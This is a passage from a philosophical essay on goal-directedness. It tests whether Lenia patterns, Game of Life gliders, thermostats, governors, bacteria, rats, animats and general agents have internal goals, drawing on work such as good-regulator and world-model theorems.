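| O2u | Turned away, more sharply as it came closer | A thin area at the centre of the front, widening toward the core |
| K4s | Followed the edge, then left in a new direction | A few places, behind areas where a square made it turn |
| K6s | Often followed the edge, and survived long overlaps | Nowhere, though some squares along its midline changed it into something else |
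| S1s | Usually died | Most of its front |

A square on one side of a pattern generally turned it toward the other side. O2u did best when it approached a region at an angle and so met it on one side. When K4s met a region head-on, it sometimes changed into a different, oscillating shape and came back out in the opposite direction. By Beer's strict standard for gliders, this would count as the death of one pattern and the birth of another.

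### How restoring a shape can change a course

The shape of each pattern is an attractor, but its heading is not. The pattern recovers its shape after many disturbances, though it may then face a new direction. Lenia's rules are the same in every direction, so a pattern that faces north is as stable as one that faces east.

A marble in a long, level gutter full of honey behaves similarly. If we push it up the side, it sinks back to the bottom, but nothing returns it to its old place along the gutter. Suppose the sides also twist near the rim. If we push the marble a little way up, it comes back to where it was. If we push it almost to the rim, it comes down further along the gutter, and a slightly harder push sends it over the edge.

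The experiments suggest that the Lenia patterns work in much the same way. A pattern turned sharply only when it recovered slowly and became badly distorted in the process, although many slow recoveries produced hardly any turn. The places where a hidden square caused large turns were next to those where it destroyed the pattern. Cool and colleagues infer that a pattern turns sharply only when a disturbance has brought it near the edge of its basin of attraction. They did not map the basin, which would take too much computation.

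This also explains the differences between the patterns. A region ahead of O2u usually disturbs the parts that make O2u turn before it reaches the parts where a disturbance is fatal. S1s has no such margin at its front. K6s is so robust that small disturbances never bring it close enough to breaking down to turn it much.

The explanation involves only the process that restores the shape, with no representation of danger. That process does not require a turn in the safe direction. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns could have turned toward the hidden regions. A pattern that did so would restore its shape by the same kind of process and then run into the region that had disturbed it.

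The researchers tested only four patterns and one kind of disturbance at one scale, and they cannot yet predict from a Lenia world's rules whether its patterns will avoid hidden regions. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated search to find patterns that survive obstacles. Such a search discards patterns that respond badly, so a safe response is no longer a coincidence. The search gives the patterns something like a history of selection, but the people who set it up chose what it would select for.

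Many surroundings change a glider's heading too. But a glider is either intact or destroyed, with no damaged state in between. The Lenia patterns pass through damaged states and recover, which makes their shape persistent, but not their heading.

### Whether keeping a shape is a goal

Cool and colleagues suggest that each pattern's goal is perhaps to keep its shape and so persist as a recognisable pattern. They would like to place a marble in a bowl, a Lenia pattern and a living thing on a single scale, based on how complex their attractors are.

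Barandiaran and Rama explain why an attractor alone cannot be a goal. If it were, whatever state a system ended up in would count as its goal, so the system could never fail. Death would then be the main goal of every living thing, since they all die.

Lenia has the same problem. An empty grid stays empty, and in these worlds faint traces of activity fade away, so the empty grid is also an attractor. When S1s dies at a hidden region, it passes from one attractor's basin into another's. The mathematics doesn't make one attractor the pattern's goal and the other its failure. Cool and colleagues could reply that only the shape belongs to the pattern, because no pattern is left once the grid is empty. That is reasonable, but it relies on the organisational view that a thing's own continuation matters in a way that other outcomes don't.

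Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, is more cautious about gliders. Biehl takes agents to be things that perceive, act and pursue goals, and checks whether Beer's work on the glider defines each of these. Beer defines a form of perception, based on the different ways surroundings can change a glider. He doesn't define action, though he mentions that an observer would interpret the glider's sequence of shapes as behaviour. Biehl finds no definition of goal-directedness in Beer's work. Biehl defines both perception and action, and a glider can act by these definitions, but the thesis leaves goals for others to define.

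One way to fill the gap would be to make survival the goal. Orseau, who later helped develop the test for agents and devices, proposed something similar with Mark Ring, using a score that is 1 as long as a chosen "heart" pattern exists on a grid and 0 otherwise. Biehl objects that someone outside the grid has to choose the pattern, and also points out that a rule under which no cell ever changes would preserve any pattern perfectly. Survival under such a rule would be no achievement, which is a good reason to require precariousness.

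*A Matter of Time* allows that a system which maintains the organisation it needs to survive may be goal-directed, but holds that an agent must also anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell can all return to a stable state, although the standards they keep to have very different origins.

O2u begins to turn only when part of a hidden region comes within the distance at which its cells respond to their surroundings. By then the region is already disturbing the pattern, though the turn may look like anticipation because none of O2u's body is inside the region yet. If the paper's definitions apply to Lenia at all, O2u might be goal-directed but would not be an agent.

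### Whether a glider can do anything badly

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) make the possibility of mistakes central to goal-directedness. They set aside whether a goal-directed system must have a goal and ask whether what it does can be too early, too late, too weak or aimed at the wrong thing.

Blood clotting is one of Hill and colleagues' main examples. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury as such. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, which blood reliably meets when something damages a vessel wall. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. A fatty deposit in an artery can present the same sequence without an injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. This mistake is possible because the marker is distinct from the injury and can occur without it.

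Nothing in the Lenia experiments clearly acts as a marker. Platelets respond to the sequence on collagen because it usually accompanies something that causes bleeding, though the sequence itself does not. In Lenia, by contrast, a hidden region turns a pattern by disturbing its growth, and a larger disturbance of the same kind kills it.

Hill and colleagues allow a marker to be part of the thing it marks, so perhaps the edge of a region could be a marker for the rest. Suppose a tiny, harmless hidden spot turned O2u to the left, into a large region that destroyed it. The way O2u restores its shape explains the turn without assuming that it was a response to danger. An observer might call the turn a false alarm, but it was a mistake only if that assumption is true.

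Markers also allow an organism to change its response while its surroundings stay the same. The roundworm *C. elegans* moves toward some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but some worms learn to avoid the smell after a bad experience. Hill and colleagues use this against field theory, since the worm's response has changed but the bacteria have not. A Lenia pattern that recovers from a disturbance regains its old shape and may have a new heading, but it keeps no record that would change its response to the next disturbance.

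Barandiaran and Rama look for error in how a system responds when it fails to reach a goal. It should try another way, adjust what it is doing or turn to something else. If it repeats itself regardless of the result, like a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme, they don't count its behaviour as goal-directed. A Lenia pattern meets one of their requirements by compensating for disturbances. But it has nothing else to turn to if it fails, and when it gets past a hidden region it carries on as before.

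By Beer's strict standard, a glider can't do badly while it still exists. This makes it different from a heart, which can beat too slowly, to the body's detriment, while the body is still alive. At each step, a glider's cells either form one of the 16 glider configurations or they don't, and if they don't, the glider no longer exists. Its surroundings can put its cycle of shapes out of sequence, but this doesn't damage it, because the result is identical to some other undisturbed glider.

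Under a looser standard, a glider that breaks up and re-forms would count as the same glider, and the time in between would count as a period of damage. But in the reflectors that enthusiasts build, the new glider forms only because someone has put the right cells nearby, so the glider's own organisation does not bring about the recovery.

Ranking outcomes by how long a glider lasts doesn't show that the glider did anything wrong. We could say it does badly if it steers into debris and lasts three steps when another turn would have let it last a thousand. But a snowflake that lands on a warm roof also lasts less time than one that lands on a cold roof, without having made a mistake.

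An error is easier to recognise in Barandiaran and Rama's own case study. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in place A, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but after a delay of a few seconds the baby often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a lack of coordination between the goal of finding the toy and a pattern of movement that the earlier trials have strengthened. The baby can make this error and still want the toy. A glider has no separate aim that its movement could fail to achieve, so it can only continue or cease.

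## What an internal goal is and how to test for one

We can test whether a system has a goal separate from its movements, as the baby with the toy does, by looking inside it for a state that specifies the outcome, changing only that state, and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

Flint's robot, which moves a vase to a spot given by a few entries in its memory, is a useful model. Suppose that it also plans its own route. The entries then have five marks of a represented goal:

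- They specify the outcome. The vase ends up at the spot they give, wherever it started and however the furniture stands.
- They exist before the outcome, while the vase is still across the room.
- They guide the choice of means. If a chair blocks one route to the spot, the robot works out another.
- They can go unfulfilled. If someone has glued the vase down, the entries stay the same although the vase never arrives.
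- They redirect the robot when someone edits them and changes nothing else. With new entries, the same arm and wheels take the vase to a new spot.

Of the conditions for an internal goal, existing before the outcome is the easiest to meet, because whatever determines an outcome comes before it. A falling stone, for example, has a height and a speed before it lands. Specifying the outcome is harder, because the outcome must change when the state changes and stay the same when other things change.

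### What earns a state the name of representation

The philosopher William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it functions as one. When someone pulls the trigger of a gun, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin's position carries information about the trigger and affects what happens next. But we understand the gun just as well if we treat the pin as only a link in a chain of causes, so we have no reason to call it a representation.

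Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) counts a state as a representation only if it bears some relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system exploits to produce an outcome. The system must produce that outcome robustly, and something must explain why it does so, such as natural selection, learning, the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival, or a designer's intention.

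The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, identifies three components of representation: the thing represented, the representation, and a user that acts on it. A reliable match between the first two is not enough without a user, as with the tree rings. A reliable match is also unnecessary. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Bechtel argues that a radiation detector's alarms would still represent leaks even if every one so far had been false.

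A state can represent how things are, like the walker's memory of where the refrigerator is, or an outcome to bring about, like the walker's intention to eat. Only the second kind is a goal, but many arguments about representation in simple machines concern the first.

### River, governor and thermostat

To send a river to a different mouth, we have to change the same land that the water runs over. The rock helps to determine the river's slope but doesn't specify it, because if uplift doubled in the earlier example, the slope would rise from 10 to 20 metres per kilometre on the same rock. When water stops in a pit, no goal is left unfulfilled, because nothing in the water or the ground still specifies the sea as its destination.

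James Watt's centrifugal governor kept a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with metal balls at the ends. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing out, and as they rise a linkage closes the steam valve. If the arms are 30 centimetres long, they hang about 34 degrees from the vertical at 60 turns a minute and about 53 degrees at 70.

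The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representations and that cognition might work in a similar way. He based this partly on the claim that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations don't need the word. They explain the valve's opening by the angle of the arms, and the angle by the speed of the engine. He concludes that the angle stands in for the speed and that the valve uses the angle in this role. Van Gelder also argued that the arms and engine influence each other continuously, in a way too subtle to describe as one standing for the other.

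Ramsey's firing pin example supports van Gelder, since the governor's arms could also be only a causal link. But even if Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms stands for the engine's current speed, not the speed it is supposed to have.

The length of the rod between the arms and the valve is the nearest thing to a target in the governor. A mechanic can adjust the rod so that the valve closes at a smaller arm angle, and the engine will settle at a lower speed. However, the rod does not fix the speed by itself. Under a heavier load, the engine needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This happens only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The same rod might hold the engine near 70 turns a minute under a light load and near 60 under a heavy one.

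A thermostat's dial does better as an internal goal. With the dial at 20 degrees, the room ends up near 20 on both mild and cold days, as long as the heater can keep up. Turning the dial to 17 brings the room to about 17 without changing the heater, the switch or the walls. If an open window keeps the room at 14, the dial stays at 20 and the heater keeps running. The dial is weakest at guiding how the room is heated, since the heater can only be on or off.

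By these tests, a thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense, though somebody else gave it that goal. It is less clear whether the dial also represents 20 degrees. The switch uses the setting, which meets Bechtel's criterion, but as Dennett points out, the same setting would regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected differently. The step from governor to thermostat is also small, since an engineer could make the governor's rod work like a dial by making the engine's speed depend less on its load.

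### Whether a glider's shape names a destination

One could object that a glider passes the editing test too. Its shape exists before it moves, and flipping the shape from left to right sends the glider along a different diagonal. Perhaps the shape encodes where the glider is going, just as the dial encodes a temperature.

A glider's shape holds too little information to specify a destination on all but a very small grid. A glider has 16 configurations, so its shape can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while specifying one cell on a 100-by-100 grid takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Two identical gliders that start in different places also arrive at different cells, so the destination depends on the starting position as much as on the shape.

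A glider also lacks a more modest internal goal, such as going south-east, even though 2 bits would be enough to specify one of the four diagonals. When an open window keeps a room at 14°C, the thermostat's dial stays at 20°C. But when debris turns a glider round, its cells take up a north-west configuration, and nothing in it stays set to south-east. The supposed goal has changed along with the behaviour, so the glider has no discrepancy to correct.

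The glider is only an arrangement of cells, so flipping its shape changes the whole glider. The edit doesn't leave other machinery in place and give it a new target. A ball's velocity as it leaves the thrower's hand exists before the ball lands, and changing it changes where the ball lands. If that were enough for a goal, every thrown ball would have one. The glider's shape and the cells around it determine its next step, and its later course results from repeating such steps.

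### Bacteria and rats

A bacterium finds food by swimming, tumbling into a new direction and swimming again. According to *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?*, it needs chemical sensors, a memory for comparing present and past concentrations, and the ability to switch between swimming and tumbling. By one estimate, it has 8,000 receptors made from five types of protein. By contrast, a feather in the wind does nothing to keep itself in the air.

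Suppose the concentration of food around a bacterium was 40 units a moment ago and is now 50. The bacterium tends to keep swimming because the concentration is rising. If we could change its record of the earlier concentration from 40 to 60, it would be more likely to tumble, even though it was heading toward the food. The cell therefore uses a record that can be wrong. Flowing water has no record of its earlier height that helps determine which way it turns.

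But this record describes past conditions. No state in the account gives the location of the food or a concentration to aim for. The closest thing to a goal is the connection that makes the cell keep swimming when the concentration rises. Reversing that connection alone should send the cell away from food, with the same receptors and motor. Unlike anything in flowing water, the connection specifies a direction of improvement, though it doesn't specify an outcome.

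*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* argues that this behaviour can be treated as cognitive without first finding representations in it. It places the burden of proof on those who disagree, who must show that representations with content exist and pick out a distinct set of processes. This is a reasonable position on the word "cognition", but it leaves open whether a bacterium has a state that specifies an outcome.

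In the clearest case among animals, reported in 1981, Dickinson and C. D. Adams gave rats a version of the devaluation test described earlier. The rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

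The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less. The experimenters had changed how much these rats valued the food without changing the lever or the rats' experience of pressing it. It seems that a state in the rat connected the lever with that particular food, and that pressing depended on how much the rat currently wanted it. Illness in general does not explain the result, since rats in both groups had been ill. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty, because it brought nothing.

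Training can remove the effect. In a 1982 study, Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The same movement can therefore come from a goal in one rat and from habit in another. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1995 that researchers can test for intentions in animals only under strict laboratory conditions. Seeing a rat walk toward food would not be enough.

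The table leaves out existence before the outcome, which every candidate has.

| System and candidate state | Specifies an outcome | Guides a choice of means | Can go unfulfilled | Redirects behaviour when edited alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River: the land | No | No | No | No, because the land is also the route |
| Glider: its shape | A heading, on an empty grid | No | No | No, because the shape is the whole glider |
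| Governor: length of the rod | Roughly | No | Yes | Yes, though the load also matters |
| Thermostat: the dial | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium: link from comparison to movement | Only a direction of improvement | Yes, between swimming and tumbling | Yes | Probably |
| Rat: value of the food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through conditioning |

### Two animats and a logic gate

The rats show that similar behaviour can have different internal causes. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) examines this in animats, simulated organisms simple enough to inspect completely. Each animat moved left or right as blocks fell toward it, and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain was a network of on-off elements, with at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between.

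Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. Signals passed only forward from sensors to motors in seven of the 13, while in the other six some elements also fed back to each other. Albantakis compares one brain of each type. Both do the task perfectly, but only the brain with feedback has parts that constrain one another in both directions. Albantakis calls those parts a causally autonomous entity and regards the other brain as a cascade of switches around which any border would be arbitrary.

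Neither animat seems to contain much that could represent its task. A perfect solution needs only two elements between the sensors and motors. Together, these elements and the motors can hold at most 4 bits. In a similar task, even larger animats held only about 0.6 bits about their surroundings beyond what their sensors were registering. Albantakis adds that even if a researcher can read such information from a brain, the brain may not use it.

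The task was in the selection rule, outside the animats. If someone reversed that rule and stopped evolution, the existing animats would keep catching small blocks. Albantakis accepts that "it tries to catch small blocks" describes them perfectly, but attributes the appearance of intention to the observer.

I think comparing a glider with the brain without feedback gives better evidence about what makes something a single system than about what gives it a goal. A glider's cells constrain one another, so it may well be more of a single system than that brain, but that would not give it a state that specifies where it is going. Integration might still be necessary for a goal to matter to the system that has it, which is closer to Albantakis's question.

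Gliders can also be parts of a machine that computes. Riegl and Thill (2024), in *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation*, simulated an AND gate on a grid of 56 by 63 Game of Life cells. A glider gun sends a stream of gliders toward a pattern that absorbs them. Up to two input gliders approach the stream from the side. If only one comes, it hits a glider in the stream and both disappear. If two come, the first collision leaves a gap in the stream and the second input glider passes through it. A glider therefore reaches the output only if both inputs were present.

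The researchers wrote a program that used all four combinations of inputs to identify which patterns were inputs, which were outputs and which were the fixed machinery. They relied on a theory of computation that does not require representations. On this theory, the gate computes because its mechanism turns certain inputs into certain outputs. An observer adds the interpretation of a glider as "true" and its absence as "false".

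The gate has no goal either, since no part of it specifies an outcome that the rest works to bring about. But a larger machine could store a target in the presence or absence of gliders and use it to choose actions. Those gliders would help represent a goal, even though each would be identical to a glider crossing an empty grid, because what a pattern represents depends on the machinery that uses it.

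### Good regulators and their models

Some theorems appear to imply that anything that reliably reaches an outcome must contain an internal model. If so, rivers and gliders may contain models that we have overlooked.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines successful regulation as keeping the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is hot half the time and cold half the time. A regulator that opens the vents when it is hot and closes them when it is cold always gets a mild greenhouse, so the entropy of the outcome is 0. A regulator that ignores the weather and opens or closes the vents at random gets a greenhouse that is mild half the time, too hot a quarter of the time and too cold a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

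According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. Its actions are therefore a function of the system's states, which Conant and Ashby call being a model of the system. The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes responds to one state with actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability toward the more common of those outcomes would make the result more predictable, so this regulator is not among the best. In a best regulator, all the actions taken in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one and drop the rest.

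The paper's title claims more than its proof shows, as the paper partly concedes. A regulator that opened either of two equally good vents at random would do just as well without being a model in this sense. The paper calls such regulators unnecessarily complex.

The larger problem is that a system can have this kind of model so easily. A graded river builds a steeper slope when it receives more sediment. If we count the river as regulating the removal of sediment, its slope "models" its load, because the slope is a function of the load. But the slope is only the result of sediment building up, and nothing in the river uses it as information about the load. A glider holds no outcome steady when its surroundings vary, except perhaps its own existence, which it maintains poorly.

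*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what "model" means. An observer first chooses which joint states of an agent and its environment are good. For a thermostat, these might be the states where the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if some set of these good states is closed, meaning a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

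The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany that internal state in the closed set. For example, if the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, we can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, so in this sense every good regulator has a model.

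Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that this can amount to very little, and they say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. Their theorem covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer gives it one belief that never changes. It also covers a detective who rules out suspects one by one, and whose beliefs depend on what the detective finds.

We can treat the glider in the same way. They suggest that the good states might be all those in which a system still exists, which suits a glider well. A glider on an empty grid continues forever, so an observer may interpret it as believing that its surroundings are empty. It would "believe" this in all four phases of its cycle, as the doorstop does in its only state. Similarly, an observer may interpret water in the sea as believing that there is no lower ground beside it. Neither interpretation reveals a state that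 we could edit.

### What a generally capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about a much narrower class of systems: agents that receive a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it. If such an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals that take many steps, one can recover from its choices an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions.

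The proof has the agent choose between bets. Suppose a door opens on an unknown fraction of attempts. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then see the door open at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then see it open more than *k* times. If a perfect agent presses blue whenever *k* is 29 or less and red whenever *k* is 30 or more, the door opens on about 30 per cent of attempts. We learn this from the agent's choices, without opening the door or looking inside the agent.

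For an event with probability *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the number of successive sub-goals and *δ* measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible performance. Each attempt at the door counts as two sub-goals, making the attempt and getting the result, and the button press adds one. With 100 attempts, *n* is 201, and for a perfect agent (*δ* = 0) the error is at most √(0.42/200) ≈ 0.046. With 1,000 attempts it is at most 0.014.

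The original proof assumed that the agent observes its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to master fewer goals than the original proof required.

These theorems don't apply to water or gliders because neither can be given a goal. For example, there is no way to instruct a stream to reach its northern mouth instead of another. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Water that always takes the steepest drop resembles that agent because the heights beside it alone determine where it flows next.

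Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the agent's knowledge of its environment, and the experimenter provides the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that it also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. They distinguish their result from Conant and Ashby's, in which the "model" could be a regulator that does the same thing in every state.

### Whether looking inside settles the matter

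*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that examining internal states does not make goal-directedness objective either. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, so there may be no common sign to look for. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse searching for cheese might be aware only of searching for something yellow.

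In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. This program did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

This is good evidence against expecting one recognisable signature for a goal across many systems. We can infer less from it about a single system whose parts we can change. These networks also had no separate place to store a target. Each had learned one way of sorting, much as each animat had evolved one way of catching blocks, so by the editing test there may have been no stored goal for the program to find.

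AI researchers are starting to combine behavioural tests with examination of a system's internals, as Arghal and colleagues did with their language model. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. Its framework is meant to cover everything from simple dynamical systems to organisms and AI.

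Another objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is harder to answer. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description could be more or less specific, and no list of candidates is complete. The paper also cites research suggesting that mice keep track of their progress through a task without explicitly representing its goal. If so, several states might together serve as the goal, as a single dial setting does in a thermostat, and an experimenter who edited only one of them could miss it.

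Interventions can still rule out some descriptions of a system's goal. If we put a warm lamp beside a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the heater switches off and the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat was therefore holding the temperature at its own sensor, which had only happened to match the temperature of the room. No such experiment can narrow the descriptions down to one, since we could always divide "the temperature at the sensor" more finely. The result of the experiment doesn't depend on us, even though we choose which descriptions to compare.
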